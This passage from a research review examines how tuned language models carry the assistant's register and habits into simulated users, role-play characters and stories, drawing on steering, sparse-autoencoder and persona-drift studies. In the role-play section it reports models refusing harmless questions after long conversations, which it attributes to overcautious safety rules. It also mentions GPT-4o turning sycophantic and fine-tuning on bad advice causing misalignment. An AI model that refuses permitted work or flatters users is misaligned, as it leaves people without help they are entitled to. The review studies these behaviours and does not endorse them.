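The researchers then gave the model 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, and had it write a request for help with each, without telling it to write as a user. A judge model scored each request from 1 to 5 for how user-like it was.

| Steering | Brevity | Informality | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the user | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 |
| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 |
| Towards the assistant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

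Shifting along a single direction therefore changed several surface features of style at once. The furniture request grew into a plan for checking the parts and tightening the fasteners when shifted towards the assistant, and shrank to two short sentences when shifted towards the user. One of those sentences still began "Could you please", the sort of phrase that simulated users overuse.

However, steering towards "the user" doesn't make the model resemble a particular user. When the model played a struggling maths student, strong steering raised the share of its messages expressing doubt to 57%, compared with 34% among real students. The similarity between simulated and real conversations rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Describing the student in the prompt and having the model reason first raised it to 3.43. When Jeong and colleagues added steering to such descriptions,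 the model expressed the individual student's habits less clearly.

Role and style are also only loosely linked when nobody steers the model. In one set of conversations, activity along the user direction correlated with a more human writing style at 0.52, or 0.38 after allowing for length. But in another set, detailed instructions about how a person writes slightly lowered that activity. A model may be able to copy someone's prose without moving further towards the user role.

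### Assistant traits in role-play and stories

A single axis can't show which of the assistant's traits remain when a model plays someone else. A sparse autoencoder gives more detail. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary:

> activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Almost all the a's are zero for any given token. Each direction d, together with its strength a, is a feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at when it is active and how the text changes when they steer with it.

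In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov and colleagues applied such a dictionary, with about 65,000 features per layer, to Gemma 3 4B, a small tuned model. They collected 42,500 samples in three settings. In the first, the model replied to users as the default assistant. In the second, a system prompt told it to be a janitor called Jamy, a teacher called Jane, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In the third, it wrote stories in which a character expressed an emotion. The users in the first two settings also expressed emotions, such as joy at getting an airline to pay for a broken suitcase handle.

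The researchers looked at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I", where they expected to find information about the speaker. At three layers, they kept 529 features that were common enough, differed between settings and had a consistent effect under steering. Fifteen of these brought out the assistant in some way. Six of those gave other characters one of the assistant's behavioural traits, such as asking whether they could help, without changing the characters' identity.

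The table shows the percentage of samples in which certain features were active. The last two rows count activity anywhere in a sample, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two.

| Feature | Assistant | Role-play | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant traits (average of six) | 81.8% | 56.6% | at most 2.2% for any of them |
| Validating the user's emotions (one of the six) | over 99% | over 99% | at most 2.2% |
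| Starting an immersive text | 7.7% | 91–100% | 100% |
| Speaking immersively | 4.3% | 45–100% | 100% |

The feature for validating emotions was active in nearly every role-play sample, whether the speaker was a teacher or a dog. The replies also showed carry-over. When the user announced the success with the airline, the assistant, Jane, Jamy and Poppy all called it "fantastic" or the "best" news, and all four added "Seriously". The robot sounded more in character, congratulating the user on "remarkably complex data".

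Danilov and colleagues found the same contrast when they steered the model. Strengthening five of the six trait features changed the assistant and the role-play personas but not the story characters. The pattern was similar in a repetition with Llama 3.1 8B, where features for the assistant's traits and nature were active in 74% of assistant samples and 56% of role-play samples on average, but in almost no stories.

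The assistant resembled Jane and the robot in different ways. Jane shared the most features for tone and subject matter with the assistant, and the robot shared far fewer at the deepest layer studied. But the features for the assistant's own traits and nature were strongest in the robot. *Story Imprinting* suggested that habits pass more easily between similar characters. If so, researchers may need to measure similarity in style and in identity separately.

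### What the comparison leaves out

The emotional prompts may exaggerate the contrast with stories. In the assistant and role-play samples, a user has just expressed a feeling, so a friendly reply might well validate it, whoever is speaking. In the story samples, the user only asks for a story, so there is nobody to comfort. A fairer comparison would include stories in which one character consoles another. If the consoling character sounded like the assistant but the trait features stayed inactive, those features would represent replying to a user rather than the assistant's manner in general.

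The samples were also only 50 tokens long, too short to show habits that appear later in a story, such as resolving every quarrel or ending on a moral. A judge model identified the effects of steering, although it agreed with a human annotator on 92% of a test sample. Both models are small, and larger ones might represent their characters more distinctly.

The way the researchers selected features creates a more serious problem. To focus on features that distinguish the settings, they discarded any whose activity was too evenly spread over the assistant, the four personas and the stories. They used the entropy measure described earlier, with a cut-off of 0.95. Suppose a feature were active in every assistant and role-play sample and in 20% of stories. Its shares of the total would be 1 ÷ 5.2 for the assistant and each persona, and 0.2 ÷ 5.2 for stories:

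> entropy = −[5 × 0.192 × log 0.192 + 0.038 × log 0.038] ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.955

A feature that is always active in conversation could pass the filter only if it was active in fewer than about 17% of stories, so the low figures for stories partly reflect the selection. The study would therefore be especially likely to miss a style that runs through everything a model writes. The repetition with Llama used the same cut-off and has the same weakness.

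### Immersion

Danilov and colleagues found no feature that produced only the assistant's way of speaking, but the assistant's speech returned when they suppressed features belonging to what they call "Immersive Simulation Mode". The last two rows of the table show the two clearest of these features. Strengthening them added literary devices and depth of character. Suppressing them simplified the character and often made the text start with an assistant's preamble, as if the assistant were trying to play the character.

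If this is right, some carry-over may result from too little immersion, even without extra assistant activity. Jane would be the most likely case, since the feature for immersive speech was active in only 45% of her samples, compared with at least 97.5% for the other personas. Being asked for a story might also matter, since the feature for starting an immersive text was active in every story the model wrote on request, but in only 20.5% of cases when it continued an opening without being asked for a story. The feature for immersive speech was active in every sample of both kinds, so the continuations still had some immersion.

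Models can also become too immersed. When Gemma spoke as the default assistant, its immersive-speech feature was active in 23% of replies to stressed users, and some replies to emotional or playful messages became theatrical. Llama's corresponding feature was never active in a first reply, but in a small test of emotional conversations it reached the level seen in role-play by the fourth turn. The researchers link this to drift along the Assistant Axis.

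### Flat stories without the assistant's traits

Li and colleagues found that tuned models' fiction converges on one way of telling a story. This is compatible with Danilov and colleagues' finding that story characters lack the assistant's traits, because Danilov and colleagues looked for a particular speaker, while Li and colleagues compared the style and emotions of whole stories. For example, a story can have too little conflict even if its detective never offers to help.

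When a model tells a story, the assistant might act as the author, influencing what kind of story the model tells while the characters keep their own identities. One early feature in Gemma was active in every story sample, and strengthening it made the model describe how the story should be written instead of telling it. Danilov and colleagues class it among the features that summon the assistant. This evidence is slight, because the feature might normally just detect a request for a story.

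Post-training may instead have flattened the model's storytelling directly, through the examples and preferences discussed earlier, without involving the assistant. The model could then keep returning to the same few settings, such as lighthouses, even with the immersion features fully active. The literary devices associated with these features might even contribute to the ornate prose that several studies found in tuned models' fiction, although nobody has compared the features' activity with how ornate a text is.

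Other evidence suggests that a model can keep up a persona's manner while still identifying as the assistant. In one experiment in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, ten agents that had lost their persona from the system prompt kept chatting without any obvious break in character, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly. The samples are small, and the study didn't measure prose style or look inside the model. *ANIMASK* (2026) similarly reports that a character can stay recognisable while the model's defaults limit what the character does.

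But the two are not fully independent, as steering towards the user showed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature in GPT-4o that, of all those in its dictionary, is the most active at the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice weakened this feature, and strengthening it again restored good behaviour. The feature also affected the prose style, as a judge model described the answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when it was strengthened and "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when it was suppressed.

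Among web documents, the same feature is most active in instructional and explanatory text. Earlier, falling back on generic explanatory prose and falling back on the model's own character looked like alternative explanations. In GPT-4o, the assistant and that kind of prose share at least one feature, so the two explanations may be harder to separate than was assumed in the experiment with different characters.

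Researchers could test how much the flattening depends on the assistant by steering a tuned model away from the assistant direction in small steps while it continues Li and colleagues' three collections of stories. Steering along a random direction would serve as a control. If the model's versions of *New Yorker* and amateur stories became distinct again and moved closer to the human endings, the assistant direction would be part of the cause. If the model stopped calling itself an AI but its stories stayed as alike as before, identity and prose style would be carrying over through different mechanisms. The steering would have to stay weak, because strong steering could make the model turn every opening into mystical poetry, which would also be a failure to adapt.

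## Assistant habits in role-play and long conversations

Suppose a game uses a language model to play a rude shopkeeper. A player asks where the lamp oil is, and at turn 2 of the conversation the shopkeeper answers:

> Can't you read? It's on the shelf behind you. Touch anything you're not buying and you're out.

At turn 40, the same question gets a different answer:

> Oh, it's you again, wasting my time. The lamp oil is on the shelf behind you, next to the candles. For indoor use, I'd suggest the smaller bottle, since it gives off less smoke. Anything else I can help you with?

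Both replies are invented. In the second, the shopkeeper still opens with an insult but then gives advice nobody asked for and offers more help, as an assistant would.

At least four causes could produce this change. The assistant's character may have returned. The model may have lost track of the role description, which by turn 40 is thousands of words back. It may be following a safety rule, such as one against abusing users. Or it may lack the skill to write forty turns of convincing rudeness. Each cause needs a different remedy. Repeating the role description, for example, won't help a model that writes poor dialogue. Most role-play tests only record how often a character fails, but some results still make one cause more likely than another. Most models in these tests date from 2025 or early 2026, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

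### Characters that fade over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vain hunter Gaston and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of 102 rounds. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about topics such as childhood memories and favourite food. In others, the user made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions there, so the questions could not affect the rest of the conversation.

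A judge model rated the characters' knowledge, their style and whether they stayed in role, and all three ratings fell as the conversations went on. The drop was significant by round 7 with ordinary requests, but only in the final rounds of the interviews. Ratings fell less for larger models, but they fell even for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

As the conversations went on, the characters' answers to personality questions came to resemble those of the same model with no role, and phrases such as "As an AI" became more common. By the end, a program that looks for distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer differences between in-character and default replies.

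This result is consistent with either the assistant's character returning or the model losing its role description, because a model without a role description behaves like the default assistant. The description was still in the context window, since even the longest conversations filled less than three quarters of it. Length alone can't explain the result either, because the gap between interviews and ordinary requests remained when the researchers compared conversations with equal numbers of tokens.

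The evidence that everyday tasks bring out the assistant persona is mixed. Requests for recipes may do so, but they also give a character less to say about himself, so Gaston's shortbread recipe will look much like anyone else's. When the researchers asked the models the same character-specific questions after both kinds of conversation, the answers got worse by about the same amount. On the personality questions, however, the models were closer to their default after ordinary requests.

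Refusals followed a different pattern. At first, models in character answered more harmful questions than the default assistant did, but over time they refused about as many. After long interviews, they also refused more harmless questions than they had at first, and more than the default assistant did. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch called Mary Sibley, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a TV show, but refused after 102 rounds. If the models were only returning to their default behaviour, they wouldn't refuse more harmless questions than the default assistant, so an overcautious safety rule is a more plausible explanation.

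Some refusals suited the character, however. Gemini, playing the sharp-tongued teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give out Minnie Mouse's address, saying that Juno was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". Another rude character, such as a shopkeeper, might well refuse similarly.

### Lost hedges in coding sessions

*ContextEcho* looked for the opposite failure, persona drift, in real sessions with the coding tool Claude Code. The main session ran to 9,643 turns. The researchers copied the conversation at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so the session itself was undisturbed. One question was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge gave 3 points to an answer fully in the assistant's manner, for instance one that disclaimed having preferences, and 0 to a confident personal claim with no hedging. For comparison, the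 models also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length:

> drift = average score after filler − average score after the session

Drift ranged from −0.15 to 1.00 across 23 models and was at least 0.30 in 17 of them. Since the filler was equally long, length alone can't have caused the drift. But Claude had written the replies in the session, so models from other companies may have been partly copying Claude's manner.

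As mentioned earlier, a short reminder largely restored the assistant's manner. The scores for four Claude models suggest that it did more than that:

| Model | After filler | After the session | After the session and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

The reminder raised every model well above its score after filler. It described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the answer to a question about a favourite language, so the higher scores are poor evidence that the models had forgotten their role. Opus 4.1 appears not to drift, but it hardly hedged even after filler, so its hedging could not fall much further.

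The researchers also counted six features of each answer, including hedges, dashes and paragraph breaks. Answers that the judge considered to have drifted tended to be longer and have more paragraph breaks. When asked for a single command with no explanation, the Claude models typically wrote between 1.5 and 10 times as much after a session as after filler. Writing long answers with many paragraphs is a familiar assistant habit, so the models were showing more of that habit even as they disclaimed preferences less.

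### Villains who give too much away

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models can play people unlike a helpful assistant. They chose 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and told each model that it was an expert actor. A judge model deducted points whenever a character acted out of keeping with the description:

> score = 5 − 0.5 × total deductions − 0.1 × largest deduction + 0.15 × number of turns the character speaks

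| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. But a rule against harmful content should most affect how models play villains, who set out to hurt people, and the largest drop came between flawed characters and egoists. The models seem to have had more trouble portraying selfishness than malice, which is better explained by a helpful character than by a safety rule.

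In one scene, two scheming rulers called Maeve and Erawan try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match. The shouting doesn't look like an assistant's courtesy carrying over, and Yi and colleagues suspect that training discourages deceit more than aggression. But the judge also deducted points because Maeve gave away the location of a key and Erawan revealed family secrets. Simulated customers similarly volunteered information, so some of the assistant's helpfulness may have carried over even into furious characters, although poor plotting could also explain the rulers' disclosures.

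The scores for individual traits don't fit an explanation based only on safety training. Deceitful and selfish villains lost about 3.5 points on average, but loyal villains lost 3.74, and even loyal paragons lost 3.43, slightly more than manipulative villains. Safety training isn't meant to discourage loyalty. The researchers also argue that strongly safety-trained models such as Claude did especially badly, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3 had the lowest villain scores. A comparison with base models would test the explanation more directly, but all the models here were tuned.

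*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) borrows fuzzing from software testing, where a program is given many varied inputs until some of them break it. GPT-5 mini played the users, and the system steered it towards kinds of behaviour it had not yet tried. One of the tested roles was a hostile game character who had to stay menacing and in character but also respect a player's safety signals. Each model played this role in 240 conversations of eight turns. Qwen3 32B overrode the safety signals in 58% of conversations and Gemma 4 31B in 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to make the opposite mistake and broke character in 73%.

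Haiku's breaks from character clustered where players used controls outside the story or stepped out of the role-play themselves, so some players may have wanted the scene to stop. The rates also overstate how often these failures happen in normal play, because the search deliberately reused scenarios that had already caused failures.

These conversations were too short for forgetting to be a likely cause. The first violation came, on average, between turns 1.8 and 4.7, depending on the role and model. Qwen's behaviour as a tutor most closely resembles the shopkeeper's unwanted advice. It was told to guide students with hints, but it gave away full solutions in 84% of conversations. Ghate and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in roles where the model had to withhold help from someone asking for it.

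### Refusing a role and staying the assistant

A model may drop a character because it objects to the role, or because it keeps answering as itself. *Personascope* (2026), by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, helps separate these causes by giving each model two scores, one for how firmly it claims to be a character, even when asked to step out of it, and one for how far the character changes its answers to questions with moral stakes. The second score depends almost entirely on refusals and harmful answers, so playing a kind character should barely change that score. The main test characters were Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie.

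GPT-4.1 gave a leader advice on silencing critical journalists when a two-sentence system prompt told it to be Voldemort. When it had only seen examples of Voldemort talking about his life, it still introduced itself as Voldemort but answered the same question as an assistant would, with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." No model in these tests took on a character's values without also taking on its identity.

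Given a system prompt to play Voldemort, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.35 out of 1 for adopting the role, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. It rarely refused to answer questions about who it was, but often answered them as the assistant. It adopted all four characters only shallowly, including Marie Curie, so a rule against playing harmful people can't be the main reason. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model's own character can override a role, because the role had no time to fade. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training makes Claude resist such prompts.

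### Judges with an assistant's habits

Language models did most of the scoring in these studies, and because they have also been through post-training, they may share the habits they are supposed to detect. A judge trained to be helpful might not penalise the shopkeeper for recommending the smaller bottle, or might even count it as good service. In one of Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, the judge compared two replies and was told to put the character first but also to consider helpfulness and harmlessness, so a rude character could lose points for being convincingly rude.

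In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as "as a data scientist", and wrote matching versions without it. When a role was present, a judge scored the reply on its register and on how well it reflected the role's perspective. All eight models scored higher on register (76 to 93 out of 100) than on perspective (47 to 80). The researchers also examined their judges unusually closely.

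The scores are weak evidence that models pick up a role's way of speaking (register) more readily than its way of thinking (perspective). Three people rated a sample, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.37 to 0.48 on register, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 on perspective. They also agreed poorly with one another on register, so the judge may not be the only problem. Ji and colleagues therefore use the register scores only as description. Many of the roles were also professional, such as cardiologist, with a register already close to an assistant's.

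The choice of judge can reverse a result. When four models scored the same 200 pairs of replies, assigning a role made the replies slightly more consistent across turns by a Qwen judge's scores (+0.11 on a five-point scale), but less consistent by GPT-5.4's (−0.45). One of the study's firmest results didn't depend on a judge, because a program checked simple constraints such as word limits. In all eight models, the share of prompts with every constraint met fell by 17 to 30 percentage points when a role was added.

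The next table lists the main judges. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | Main judge | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Selene Mini | one author gave the same score on 64% of character ratings and 98% of refusals |
| *ContextEcho* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | κ = 0.42 with a second model |
| Ghate and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | matched human raters 76% of the time, and they matched each other 77% |
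| Ji and colleagues | Qwen3.5 397B | κ = 0.60 to 0.70 with three human raters |
| Berczi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | a second model scored some answers again |

GPT-4.1 was also one of the models Berczi and colleagues tested. Checking with a second model can't reveal a bias that both models share. The wording of a question can matter as much as the judge. In one of Berczi and colleagues' tests, a leading question produced the expected answer 80% of the time, while a more open version never did.

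Counting grammatical features would add a measure that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Researchers could remove stage directions from existing transcripts and score the characters' lines on Biber's dimensions. Yi and colleagues' characters come from published fiction, so the original dialogue could serve as the human baseline, although models may have memorized some of it. Researchers would still need the judge, because the counts miss most aspects of conduct.

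### Scoring the shopkeeper

A grader could score the shopkeeper's conduct with four yes-or-no questions. Is he impatient? Does he keep unrequested advice to himself? Does he let the customer go without offering more help? Does he stay in the story? The reply at turn 2 passes all four. The reply at turn 40 passes only two, because he is still impatient and still in the story. People should score at least a sample of the replies without knowing which turn they come from.

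Scoring Dimension 1 takes more text, because stable counts require 400 words. The first reply has 17 words and the second 41, so researchers would need 24 replies like the first or 10 like the second. They could run the conversation many times with the same customer lines, ask about the lamp oil at both points, and combine the answers from each point into texts of equal length. They would also need lines that human writers wrote for the same shopkeeper.

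The invented results below apply the pull index from earlier to conduct as well as to Dimension 1.

| Text | Conduct (out of 4) | Pull | Dimension 1 | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written lines | 3.8 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Model at turn 2 | 3.7 | 0.03 | 22 | 0.09 |
| Model at turn 40 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary assistant answers | 0 | 1 | −10 | 1 |

By turn 40, both scores have moved towards the assistant. The two shifts can't be compared exactly, because one score comes from a short checklist and the other from grammar. Reporting both would still reveal a shopkeeper who talks in character but behaves like an assistant, or one who refuses to help, as the character would, but speaks in the formal style of a company report.

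These scores still don't identify the cause. For that, researchers would have to change one part of the test at a time:

| Change | Result that would point to a cause |
|---|---|
| Repeat the role description just before the question, at turn 2 and at turn 40 | If it helps much more at turn 40, the model had probably lost track of the role |
| Make the shopkeeper lazy and unhelpful but never insulting | If he now stays in role, a rule against abuse is more likely |
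| Ask for the same line as dialogue in a novel | If the line is still unconvincing, the model may lack the skill |
| Use copies of the model trained to have different characters, with the role description repeated | If each shopkeeper slips towards his own copy's habits, the trained character is the likely cause |

The reminder should repeat the original role description word for word. If it added "don't offer help", it would give the model the answer, much as the reminder in *ContextEcho* did. The test at turn 2 is included because repeating an instruction may make it more effective even when the model hasn't forgotten anything.

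The shopkeeper's change may have more than one cause. A fading role description could explain why he weakens over forty turns, while the trained character explains why he becomes helpful rather than confused. The copies with different characters therefore need a fresh reminder of the role, since without one each might return to its own default simply because the role had faded. Asking for a line in a novel also has a weakness, because models rarely show the assistant's traits in stories. A good line would show that the model can write a rude shopkeeper, but not that it can keep playing one while a customer is talking to it.

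Researchers should also run a version in which a human writes the shopkeeper's earlier lines. Otherwise, if the model offers help once, at turn 10, it may copy that lapse in later replies, and its behaviour at turn 40 would mostly reflect that one mistake.

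## Which mismatches count as faults

A register mismatch is the distance between an assistant's language and the language people use in that setting. Calling it a fault requires a standard for what the text should have been like. A game studio that asked for a rude shopkeeper will count a polite one as a fault, but a hospital probably won't complain that its chatbot is more patient than its busiest receptionist, even if the mismatch is just as large. Developers have published their own standards, though these leave some hard cases open.

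### What developers want to vary and what they want to hold

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. An earlier version had one section on formatting and another on the default conversational style, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as warm, empathetic and helpful. The style section also explained how to adapt that default. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. Neither version, then, asks for a warm reply to everyone.

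The Spec ranks its instructions by how easily users can set them aside. Users can't override root-level rules. They can override user-level principles, but only explicitly, while context alone can override guidelines. In the February 2025 version, for example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). By the same reasoning, a request for a rude shopkeeper should lift any default of politeness, even if the studio doesn't ask for that separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with the old one and finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

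Objectivity is a firmer default than some others. Newsroom America reports that models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not infer such a wish from what they think people want to hear. A model asked to talk like a pirate can swear even if nobody mentioned swearing, but it shouldn't slant its answers to match a user's apparent politics.

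The new Spec also has a section on context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, explains that a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and that something suitable in a private reply may be out of place in an email. In one of the Spec's examples, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. The model has to notice that the audience has changed, as a writer must when choosing a register.

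Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The version published in January 2026 compares Claude to an actor, who can adapt voice and tone to the setting and take on a persona while keeping the same values and personality underneath. Its honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or a role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to change its register without changing its values. But a good actor's own personality hardly shows in some parts, so the comparison doesn't settle how much of Claude's personality a player should notice when Claude plays a shopkeeper in a game.

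Developers and their critics can also disagree about what counts as style. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI cut back "love humanity", which used to have its own section, as a matter of style, and argues that loving humanity is a value. The two messages to Sam suggest that both sides have a point. The short one has almost no warm words, but it apologises and proposes another day, so a writer can be considerate without an assistant's usual signs of warmth. Counting warm words would therefore wrongly fault a model that dropped those signs but kept the value, and would miss the fault in a model that lost the value but still sounded warm.

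These documents describe developers' aims. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their developers' own specifications and reports significant gaps. One of its examples is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. OpenAI's *Model release notes* also record a January 2026 change to make GPT-5.2 Instant better at adapting its tone to the context. Users could already choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji.

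### Four standards

At least four standards are in play, and a text can meet one while failing another:

- **Usage:** the text resembles what people write in that situation. The distance measures described earlier all assume this standard.
- **Request:** the text does what the user asked for.
- **Readers:** the text satisfies the people who read it, who are often not the people who asked for it.
- **Fixed norms:** the text keeps to certain rules, such as not deceiving anyone, whatever the other standards would allow.

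The request standard is harder to apply when people ask for things they later regret, as they sometimes do. Mowshowitz quotes an example from OpenAI's new Spec in which a user might regret sending an angry email. The model may mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. If an assistant's courtesy led it to quietly soften the email, that would be a fault by OpenAI's own standard, even if the result was a better email.

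Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new version is that many of its examples have answers nobody would dispute, so they don't help with difficult cases. The three invented cases below are harder because the standards conflict.

### A condolence message

A user asks for a message to a colleague, Marta, whose father has died. People often write something short and conventional:

> So sorry to hear about your dad. Thinking of you. Let me know if there's anything I can do.

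The last sentence is an offer of help, which was a fault in the shopkeeper and in the assistant's message to Sam, but people do write such offers in condolences. A program that counted offers of help as signs of carry-over would wrongly flag this message unless it compared the count with that in real condolences.

Longer letters often include a memory of the person who died. To match their past-tense verbs and frequent use of "he" closely, a model would need a memory too, but it has none unless the user supplies one. It could score higher on the usage standard by inventing an afternoon when Marta's father fixed the user's bicycle, and Marta might then repeat the story to her family. The honesty norm rules out inventing a memory, however natural the letter sounds.

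The October version of OpenAI (2025) discusses a similar request, from a user who wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband. It says the model should ask what she has in mind and whether there are memories to include. Its example of a bad reply is a finished card that calls the husband's love "a guiding light". Asking questions is typical of an assistant and would be absurd in the card itself, but the questions go to the user, and the recipient never sees them.

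The case is further complicated because the letter has two readers. The user may be pleased with a long, polished letter. Marta may be touched by it too, then feel differently if she learns how it was written. OpenAI's value of care covers the circumstances of everyone affected, so her view should count, but a thumbs-up button in the chat window records only the user's.

### A propaganda pastiche

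A history teacher asks an assistant for a radio broadcast in the style of wartime propaganda, set in an invented country, for pupils to analyse in class. Real propaganda broadcasts are one-sided and free of doubt. The assistant would spoil the exercise if, out of habit, it had the announcer acknowledge the enemy's perspective or remind listeners to check several sources.

Usage and the request agree here, and the developers' norms allow it. The teacher's explicit request for a slant overrides OpenAI's default of objectivity, and under Anthropic's constitution the announcer's claims aren't Claude's own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also gives a general reason for not letting a model refuse such work merely because it disapproves: if models chose which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

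The standards conflict if the teacher asks for a broadcast about a real minority, accurate to the period. The closest match to the originals would include slurs and invented crimes, which harm minimisation weighs against. The pupils know what they are hearing, but someone who finds a clip online without the lesson may not. One compromise is to keep the slogans, the certainty and the constant "we" and "they", but leave out false accusations against real people. A historian could fairly object that this makes propaganda look milder than it was, though the teacher could address that by playing a genuine recording.

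### A reply in a community's dialect

Someone in Glasgow asks a chatbot "whit time does the chemist shut the morra?", meaning tomorrow. Here are two possible answers:

> Five tomorrow, half an hour earlier than usual.

> Och aye, it shuts at five the morra, pal! Haste ye back!

The second answer is closer to the user's dialect, but it sounds like a caricature of Scots. Dialect belongs to the speaker, so matching the situation requires a short, informal answer but not Scots. The usage standard doesn't settle whether the assistant should use Scots unless it specifies whose usage counts, since a neighbour would probably answer in Scots but a pharmacist who had just moved from Leeds wouldn't try to.

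A user who spells a question in their own dialect hasn't asked the model to imitate it. The model may also overdo the imitation, as models did when Bassignana and colleagues told them which social group a writer belonged to. But standard English isn't always safe either. Some speakers may take it as a correction, particularly if teachers used to correct them, and it won't help a Glaswegian playwright who wants dialogue in Scots. Speakers of the dialect are best placed to judge the replies, and a general pool of raters could easily miss that an imitation sounds like mockery.

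### Whether readers notice or mind

Readers' opinions matter for all three cases, but there is less evidence about them than about the texts. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested 254 native speakers of Czech. They had GPT-4o continue Czech texts of many kinds, then cut its continuations and the human originals to about 100 words each. Each participant saw 17 pairs and decided which text was easier to read and which a person had written. Some learned the right answer after every pair, and the rest only at the end.

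Without feedback, people were right 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. When they were most certain, they were wrong more often than right. With feedback, they were right 65.1% of the time, and the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each further pair. So people can learn to notice the difference, but most don't reliably at first. How often they used AI had no measurable effect.

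In about 70% of pairs, the readers found GPT-4o's text easier to read. They tended to assume that the easier text was the human one, which misled them. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when the reader found the human text easier. Feedback reduced this ratio to a little over three.

The readers' preference for the model's text matters. In the earlier corpus study, models strayed furthest from human usage in Czech, yet these readers still found GPT-4o's Czech easier to read. A vaccine leaflet that is easier to read than usual is an improvement, and a measure that records only its distance from human leaflets wrongly treats that improvement as a fault.

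The finding may not hold for every kind of text, however. The human corpus includes transcribed speech, which is hard for anyone to read, as well as internet writing and published prose. Text can also be easy to read without suiting the occasion. In the pair that the researchers print, the human text follows an unhappy conductor who closes his eyes and sees a viola player blowing him a kiss. GPT-4o's text, which is very easy to read, introduces Patrik, an expert on fungi, and spends several sentences on his love of mushrooms, including their smell and shape. In the study mentioned earlier, Clark and colleagues reported the opposite result for leading models, so the result may depend on the language, the model and the kind of text.

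Milička and colleagues also tested whether register distance helps readers tell the texts apart. They scored each pair on eight Czech dimensions and computed the overall distance between the two texts. That distance didn't significantly predict correct answers, either without feedback (p = 0.052) or with it (p = 0.95).

The direction of a mismatch mattered more than its size, at least without feedback. Readers were more likely to recognise GPT-4o's text when it was more static, more prepared or more cohesive, or covered more themes, than the human text. They seem to have expected a machine to write like an official report. When GPT-4o shifted towards lively, spontaneous prose, they were more likely to take its text for the human one. An overall distance treats the two shifts as equal, so it can't capture this difference. With feedback, only a shift towards general statements still made a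 significant difference, and with eight tests, at least one significant result would appear by chance about a third of the time.

The weak result for overall distance doesn't prove that readers are indifferent to register. The texts were a quarter of the length usually needed for stable counts, so the measured distances must contain a good deal of noise, and noise in a predictor hides its effect. In the simplest case:

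> measured effect ≈ true effect × true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

If noise makes up half the variance in the measured distances, the effect looks half its true size. The statistical model also included the shifts on all eight dimensions, so it tested only whether the overall distance adds anything beyond those shifts.

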